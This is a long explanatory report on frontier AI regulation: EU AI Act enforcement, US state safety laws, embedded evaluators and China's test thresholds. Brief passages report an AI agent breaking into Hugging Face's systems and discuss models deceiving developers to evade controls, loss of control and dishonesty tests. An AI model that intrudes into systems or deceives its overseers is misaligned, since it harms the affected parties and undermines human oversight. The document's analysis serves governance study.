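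For most of the listed areas, the provider does the assessment itself. Some products need an independent inspector, called a notified body. Officials judge systems against a set standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* summary, if the CE mark or required documents are missing, the authority first gives the provider a deadline to fix the problem, and restricts or recalls the system only if the problem persists.

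This procedure has not yet begun. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products. The technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. The EU also argued that complying without standards would cost too much to justify keeping the original date. By the test of who can move a limit and why, the EU weighed at least the timing of this procedure against cost.

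The delay will exempt some systems long after the new date. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before then can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements until it changes the design significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 might therefore never go through the procedure. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

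### Models with systemic risk

The Act regulates general-purpose models differently, because a provider cannot list in advance everything customers will do with one. It singles out models with "systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission expects providers of these models to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

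The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

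This threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capabilities. Its main advantage is that a regulator can work out the figure before anyone has tested the model. However, it becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because developers then get the same ability from fewer operations. The European Commission says the threshold is under review.

Crossing the line brings duties and no ban. *Article 55* of the Act requires the provider to:

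- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

The article does not specify how much risk is too much and leaves that question to a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025.

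### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and sets out a fixed sequence of steps for their providers.

The provider first identifies risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that its model might create, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.

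It then analyses each risk. Staff collect what is already known, test the model, trace the steps from a capability to a harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They have to keep collecting evidence after release.

Next the provider compares the result with acceptance criteria it has written. These must be measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider may add estimates of risk, and must leave a safety margin in case the tests understate the model's abilities or the safeguards work less well than expected.

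The provider may proceed if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards, restrict the release, or withhold or withdraw the model, and then assess the risks again before going further. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Suppose a company's tests show that a new model gives novices serious help with a virus. If the company's criteria allow that ability only behind strong filters, it must build the filters and test them before release, but it does not have to remove the knowledge from the model. The developer runs the security mechanism, and the AI Office checks how well it does so.

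The Code's rule against proceeding when a risk is unacceptable is its closest equivalent to a prohibition. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, but it has signed the Code and so is still committed to following this rule in Europe. The two positions are compatible largely because Anthropic writes its own criteria for unacceptable risk, and whether developers should have that power is disputed.

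The Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign still have the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and that signing one creates no presumption of compliance.

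### What the Commission can do, and has done

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 93* of the Act also lets it ask a provider to comply with its basic obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

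A provider can be fined for ignoring what the article calls a "request". The Commission can request mitigation only if its own evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Before the Commission makes any request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

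A recall would affect customers much as the US order of June 2026 did. But a European provider would know which law it was accused of breaking, and could challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. The process could end in a bargain like the one Anthropic struck with Washington, but in Europe such a bargain is a formal stage of the procedure.

The known uses of these powers so far are requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates it to 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries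 of their training data.

In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 11 September, when asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their house in order and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously linked a recall to specific incidents. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", although this was not true of the high-risk rules.

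It is uncertain whether the Commission would carry out the threat. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Recalling an American model would also have political consequences. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Campaigners want early action for this reason. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years, and urged the Commission to focus on the few companies with the most capable models before a major incident forced it to.

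### Certifiable products and optimisable systems

The Act's vocabulary reflects its origins in product law. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts from the EU, the US and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They wanted to know why governments that all talk about "safety" and "risk" regulate so differently. They borrowed Foucault's idea of a *dispositif*, the combination of laws, institutions, language and technical practices a government uses to deal with a problem, and looked for traces of it in how the texts connect words.

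Their program moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. To separate meaningful pairs from common words that meet by chance, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. Guo and Zhang used the pairs to build a network for each jurisdiction, then measured how many other terms each term is linked to (degree centrality) and how well connected those linked terms are (eigenvector centrality).

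| Measure | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | High risk, 0.367 | Risk, 0.388 | Safety/security, 0.286 |
| Best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, 0.455 | Education, 0.437 | Generated content, 0.484 |
| Closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health, 0.517 | Robustness, 0.383 | Stability, 0.242 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure to keep in line with social and political order. On this view, the three regulate different things under the same name, so agreeing on shared principles will not make their rules converge.

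The European result is fairly solid. "Health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of them with "safety", although "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European law. The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability", the two terms closest to "safety", each appear in only 15 windows. Because a sliding 15-word window captures each occurrence of a word 15 times, each term apparently occurs just once in the American texts. The published scores imply only about 2,000 windows for the whole US corpus, against about 7,400 for the EU. The word "right" also has more links in the American network (0.367) than in the European one (0.306), which fits poorly with a contrast between a European focus on rights and an American focus on optimisation.

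Guo and Zhang acknowledge that even a much larger corpus would measure vocabulary and not enforcement. "Conformity assessment" has the highest score of its kind in the EU network, yet the Act's procedure of that name will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The American texts include President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the study ends before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. "Certifiable product" describes the high-risk rules well, but it suits the rules for frontier models less well because no inspector certifies those models before release.

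### Technical fixes or refusal

Some critics object to regulating AI by risk at all. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that such regulation tends to assume people will use a technology despite its harms, and then tries to correct its faults. This approach favours problems that engineers can measure and repair. It also gives the people affected few chances to say they do not want the system at all.

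The high-risk rules illustrate the complaint. An assessor can find that a hiring tool has poor data or inadequate documentation, and the provider can fix both, but nobody in the conformity procedure decides whether employers should use software to rank applicants. The rules for general-purpose models have a similar bias, because the developer defines the risk, chooses the tests and proposes the remedy, and it will naturally look for remedies that let it sell the model.

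The usual reply is that refusing a general-purpose model would be far too broad. A law against every model that can produce a fake nude would cover most good image generators, along with their uses in film, fashion and medicine. The history of the nudification ban supports this reply. Lagodinsky set out to ban the technology, but the final law protects development of the capability and calls for safeguards.

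That is a good argument against banning models, but not against banning uses. The EU banned employers from using AI to read their workers' emotions without taking any general-purpose model off the market, and it could add hiring tools to Article 5 in the same way. Prohibition is harder when the harm comes from a few malicious users among millions. A biological attack, for example, is already a crime, so banning that use of AI would add little. In such cases, the Act relies on the developer to withhold a model if it cannot reduce the risks, and on the Commission to intervene if the developer gets this wrong.

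## State laws, audits and resident evaluators in the United States

Congress has passed nothing comparable to the EU's AI Act, so the main American laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models are those of California, New York and Illinois. All three states allow companies to build and sell models with dangerous abilities, but require the largest developers to write down how they manage the danger, follow what they wrote and report serious incidents. In Foucault's terms this is mostly discipline, because outsiders examine and correct the developer while the capability stays lawful.

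### The licensing proposal and SB 1047

Stricter proposals came first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that frontier models need their own rules for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model it has released, and abilities spread quickly to other developers. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not all endorse every claim.

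Anderljung and colleagues wanted a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to show officials who was building what, and a means of enforcement. The mildest option was voluntary certification, though they doubted it would be enough. A government could also create an authority to penalise developers that broke the standards, or require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. The standards would tie each release decision to a risk assessment, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. They expected many models to fall between these extremes and be released with safeguards. They also warned against overregulation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

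In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that prohibited the release of some AI models but did not require a licence. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some large modifications of them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy of the final text, contains the central rule, which barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers also could not use such a model internally, except to train it, test it or comply with the law. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

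The word "unreasonable" left room for judgment in a rule that otherwise reads like a ban. Developers could take safeguards into account when they tested a model, so a model with detailed knowledge of viruses might have been lawful if it had a strong filter. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how the developer's safety plan compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, so the standard would have depended partly on existing industry practice.

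SB 1047 would not have required official approval before a release, but it would have let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction. It is the only one of these state measures with an explicit way to stop a dangerous release. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill would also have required developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2026 and to be able to shut a model down completely.

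Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a model's most basic functions, regardless of where the model was used. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

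Newsom then convened a working group to draft an alternative policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the vetoed bill, so his complaint about small models applies equally to it. SB 53 differs mainly in that it requires much less of developers, with no ban on risky releases and no audit or shutdown requirement.

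### Three laws from one template

New York and Illinois largely copied California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state-level model for regulating frontier developers. All three laws define a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and count the computing used for later modifications. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, and the heavier ones apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

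The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

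| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
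| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Filing needed to operate | None | Every two years | Every year |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, or punish safety staff who report a serious danger. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours.

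New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the resulting amendment in March 2026.

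The amendment, set out in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the whole original article with one that contains no rule against deploying an unreasonably risky model. That rule was the only provision that limited what a developer could release. The amendment also lowers the maximum penalties from the $10 million and $30 million reported in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* to $1 million and $3 million. The core transparency requirements remain largely intact, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says.

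Some summaries of New York's law mix the original and amended versions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still lists a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum computing cost of $100 million for New York. The amended law uses 50 casualties and has no minimum cost.

New York kept one rule that looks like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and Illinois copied this rule. But the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe. The rule therefore amounts to the registration that Anderljung and colleagues proposed, without the licensing. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

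The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It does not have to delay or withdraw a model after an unfavorable audit.

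Federal law could still displace these state laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois acted despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The White House had already issued an order threatening states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Illinois will let a developer follow a federal regime instead of its own, but only if that regime includes equivalent independent audits.

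### When a company writes its own norm

Under the three state laws, the state decides which subjects the framework must cover and requires the developer to follow it, but the developer sets most of the standards. The developer decides how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply, which safeguards are good enough and how much risk may remain. In Foucault's example of military drill, by contrast, the instructor decided how soldiers should load a rifle and corrected those who did it differently.

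A developer can therefore change the norm when it is inconvenient, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could lawfully drop a promise as important as Anthropic's old promise to pause by publishing a new document and a paragraph of explanation. California's attorney general can also sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. Because a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, a careful lawyer will probably advise the company to promise less.

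The laws still discipline developers in a limited way, by making it harder for a company to claim one practice in public and follow another, and by covering companies that would otherwise have published little. Legislators in California and New York noted that the major developers already had voluntary frameworks but that not all of them disclosed enough. Each law makes such frameworks mandatory and requires developers to explain how they incorporate national standards and industry best practice, so a company that ignores what its competitors do must do so publicly. The norm is likely to settle near the industry average, which would help correct the least careful developers but have little effect on the rest.

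An audit strengthens enforcement of a developer's safety framework without changing what the framework requires. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as adding independent verification to rules that had relied on developers' own documents. An auditor could have caught a failure like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters, as long as the framework required those filters. But the auditor would have no clear duty to object if the framework required too little.

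The laws are stricter than the companies in one respect. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model). Anthropic's policy lets the company compare its models with competitors' models, and it defended Fable 5 that way in June 2026. That defense would not qualify for the exclusion in any of the three states.

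The laws are weakest at counting near misses. Each state will publish anonymised figures on critical safety incidents, starting with California in 2027, but most of the definition requires that somebody has already come to harm. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign government would not have to report the theft under that heading if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have counted the theft itself if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The only category that clearly covers near misses is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, and it applies only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A state that receives no reports will therefore learn very little about how close its developers have come to a disaster.

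The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, even the $3 million fine is only 0.015%. The EU could fine the same developer up to $600 million for breaching the EU's rules on general-purpose models. A large developer will probably worry more about bad publicity, or an employee reporting a breach, than about the fine.

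### Regulating developers instead of models or uses

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan offered a theory that suits these laws well. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to the large companies that build the most powerful systems, instead of to particular models or uses. Financial regulators already work this way, supervising a bank or an insurer as a whole while its products change. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office.

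The main argument against regulating uses of AI is that it puts the work of compliance on every business that adopts the technology, which can discourage adoption, even if the rules appear to leave developers free. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed to the EU AI Act and the American state bills modelled on it.

Their case against regulating models depends on problems with the training threshold. No research had shown that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. The figure was a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, and it began to fail almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by using more computing power on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047.

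The threshold is also hard to measure:

- A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether that computing counts.
- Training runs fail and restart, so some of the work happens twice.
- A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious point at which training ends.
- A model above the threshold might discover a better design for one that stays below it.

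States could answer these questions differently, and developers could plan their training to stay just under the threshold. A law could instead name dangerous abilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought researchers did not yet agree on what these were or how to measure them. Such abilities would also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess.

Under one proposal, a law could apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a certain amount. The company's procedures would then be examined, including some that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting secret training methods or preventing an employee from sabotaging safety-critical systems. The proposal leaves open how strict the requirements should be. The main purpose, at least at first, would be to help the public and the government learn how serious the risks are.

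The state laws only partly follow this advice. The $500 million revenue test applies to the company, and New York adopted it in place of an older definition based on computing. But the laws cover a company only if it has also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so every measurement problem on the list remains. Revenue is also a poorer test than spending, because a start-up with billions in investment and no customers could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

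Regulating the developer makes the most sense when a company uses its models internally. A law that took effect only at release would miss a model that a company used for months to write its own security software or train its successor. All three states ask for summaries of the risks from internal use. Regulating developers does less about a small company with a dangerous specialised model, which worried Newsom. Ball and Ramakrishnan accepted that rules on models and uses would still have some role.

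### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers agreed to closer examination than any of these laws required. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff continuing access similar to an employee's, an arrangement that makes these outside assessors "embedded evaluators". Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

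OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

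An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, whereas under these arrangements an evaluator such as METR can assess whether the company's view of the risk is correct. METR had already done this in its October review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, so giving up the veto is a real concession. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment show that the right to redact still matters a great deal.

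Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. American regulators permanently assign examiners to the largest banks, where they can follow decisions as managers make them. METR's staff have similar access but less authority. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to correct a problem. METR is at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it, and a right to see documents and publish conclusions does not let an evaluator block a release.

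METR has no agency to act on its findings, but publicity partly makes up for this. Bank examiners' findings are generally confidential, so the public relies on the examiners' agency to act on them. Customers, journalists and legislators can read what METR publishes, which gives a company a reason to correct a problem before the report appears. This works only if METR is willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation it needs for access. METR now works inside two competing developers. This helps it compare their practices, but it also means that much of the public's independent knowledge about both companies comes from one small organisation.

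New York's approach may be closer to bank supervision. The state put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, but the amended RAISE Act does not let it approve or refuse a model.

### Audits that could stop a release

A developer can comply with all three state laws and still release a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous, if its framework allows the release and it describes the risk honestly. Some advocates of stricter regulation therefore want an audit that a model must pass before release. A regulator would set a safety standard, and the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model meets it. An independent auditor would test the argument, and the regulator could refuse to allow the release. The regulator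 could also reconsider its decision if incidents were reported after release. The rule could apply first to the ten or so largest developers.

The best argument for such a rule is that if every developer has to pass the same audit, a cautious company loses much less to competitors by waiting than it would under a voluntary promise like Anthropic's. A refusal would also push the developer to fix its safeguards more than it would prohibit the capability, since the model could go on sale once those safeguards met the standard.

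The most obvious objection to audits before release is that they delay access to new models. If an audit takes two months and a developer finishes a new model every four, customers, including hospitals, vaccine researchers and people who repair software flaws, will spend half their time without the newest one. The developer could meanwhile keep using the model internally, unless the audit covered internal use, as SB 1047's prohibition would have done. Requiring an audit only before public release might therefore widen the gap between what a company can do and what everyone else can do, without reducing the risks that arise inside the company.

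The science may not be ready either. An early draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits of developers' compliance with their own safety plans, but not until 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "nascent" industry time to grow. The final law dropped the audits. Certifying that a model is safe is much harder than checking whether a company followed its plan, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report suggest.

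Supporters reply that aviation regulators also began before the science was mature, and that their demands helped to produce it. The analogy is weak because aviation investigators could learn from frequent crashes, while AI has had no catastrophe of the kind these audits are meant to prevent. Without such evidence, the outcome of an audit depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The most capable models might all fail if developers must prove them safe with high confidence, but nearly all would pass if auditors must prove them dangerous. A regulator would have to set a standard between these two, and nobody has yet shown how to write one that two auditors would apply in the same way.

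Regulatory capture is a danger because the regulated companies know the most and can afford the best lobbyists. Anthropic was among those whose concerns led Illinois lawmakers to clarify the auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The state's emergency agency and Republican senators also had concerns, so this is weak evidence of capture. A better reason to worry is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor under the Illinois system. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a motive to be lenient even when its fee does not depend on the result. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors, comparing their findings with those of government testers, and paying outsiders who find what an auditor missed.

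These objections are good reasons not to give today's auditors the final decision on every model. They are weaker reasons to have no release standard, because the federal government stopped two models in June 2026 under export rules that contain no safety test. A developer facing a pre-release audit would know the standard in advance and could appeal against a refusal. The Illinois audits could show which auditors are competent enough to make release decisions, but the first will not begin until 2028.

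## How much risk is acceptable, and who sets the limit

Any regime that tolerates a danger within bounds needs a stated limit on risk, as would an audit that could stop a release. The American state laws let the developer set the limit. China sets percentage limits for chatbots and other generative AI services, but these cover objectionable content, not catastrophes.

### China's pass marks

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI cover services for the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 17, a provider must pass a security assessment and register its model with regulators before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). It must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individuals' rights. Providers of 796 services had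 completed this procedure, known as filing, by 28 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 2026).

The tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight are mainly political or social, such as inciting separatism, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The standard describes three banks of test questions, which need updating at least once a month.

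| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third question bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A provider therefore cannot pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. Anthropic and OpenAI also have to trade missed dangers against false alarms, but they choose their own false-alarm rate, while in China the state caps it.

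These figures set a numerical tolerance, in effect one of Foucault's bandwidths, since up to one test answer in ten may contain something the state objects to. Under the filing procedure, a provider that misses any of the three figures fails that part of the assessment, and it must pass the assessment before it can launch.

The averages can hide a complete failure on one subject. A bank of 2,000 questions could contain as few as 50 on separatism, and a model that failed only those 50 would score 97.5%. The model could also answer all 20 separatism questions in a bank of 500 that it should refuse, and its refusal rate would still be 96%. An average is a suitable limit when society can tolerate each individual failure. It would be a poor limit for biological weapons, where one detailed answer could matter more than all the others.

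The standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so providers have a strong reason to meet it. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions in its *Translation Snapshot* (2025) how closely Chinese companies will follow such standards while rushing to develop new models. It describes the main purpose of an earlier draft as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable.

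### Red lines for catastrophes

The 31 risks do not include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary template for such a framework, with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line, for example by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, can lead to restrictions on development or release.

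Official documents have moved in the same direction but have not set a limit. TC260, the committee responsible for the content standard, published its non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026. The framework calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risks, which implies that nobody has agreed on them yet. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That could matter more than another framework, because companies would have to obey it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led benchmark in preparation in July was aimed at more familiar problems, such as data leaks and hallucinations.

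The most direct call for a limit came in November from a World Internet Conference programme whose contributors include Chinese companies and foreign academics. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, its report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. The report does not represent any government's position, and China does not appear to have extended its pass marks to catastrophic risk.

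### Limits in older industries

Several older industries state limits on the risk of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from aviation, nuclear power and other fields. A few AI companies also set numerical limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), xAI, which makes Grok, had a framework with limits on the answers its models gave in tests.

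| Regime | What the figure counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| xAI, biology and chemistry | Restricted questions that the model answers | Under 1 in 20 |
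| xAI, loss of control | Dishonesty on a test called MASK | Under 1 in 2 |
| Anthropic's biological filters | Days with a highly effective public jailbreak | At most 1 in 5 to 10 |

The aviation and nuclear figures measure disasters and deaths, while the AI figures measure how models and filters behave. A model that answers one restricted question in 25 meets xAI's limit, but it could be very dangerous if that answer is the one an attacker needs. A model could also pass despite being dishonest almost half the time on MASK.

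Frontier developers mostly describe their limits on harm in words such as "severe" or "significant", partly because a very low rate is hard to check. The 3/*n* formula for years without a catastrophe also applies to flight-hours, so an airline would need three billion hours without a failure to confirm the aviation figure directly. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts, which they can test. An AI developer has no comparable parts to test, and people trying to misuse its model will change their methods when one fails.

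If a risk falls between the two British nuclear figures, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The operator has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit, so it must adopt a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth. A risk above the upper figure is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

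AI safety frameworks mostly resemble the middle of this scheme, but they set no number at either edge. Anthropic also weighs costs less strictly, since it ruled out stronger protection against jailbreaks because the cost would be "disproportionate" rather than "grossly disproportionate". The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to write measurable criteria for acceptable risk, but developers base these mainly on what a model can do.

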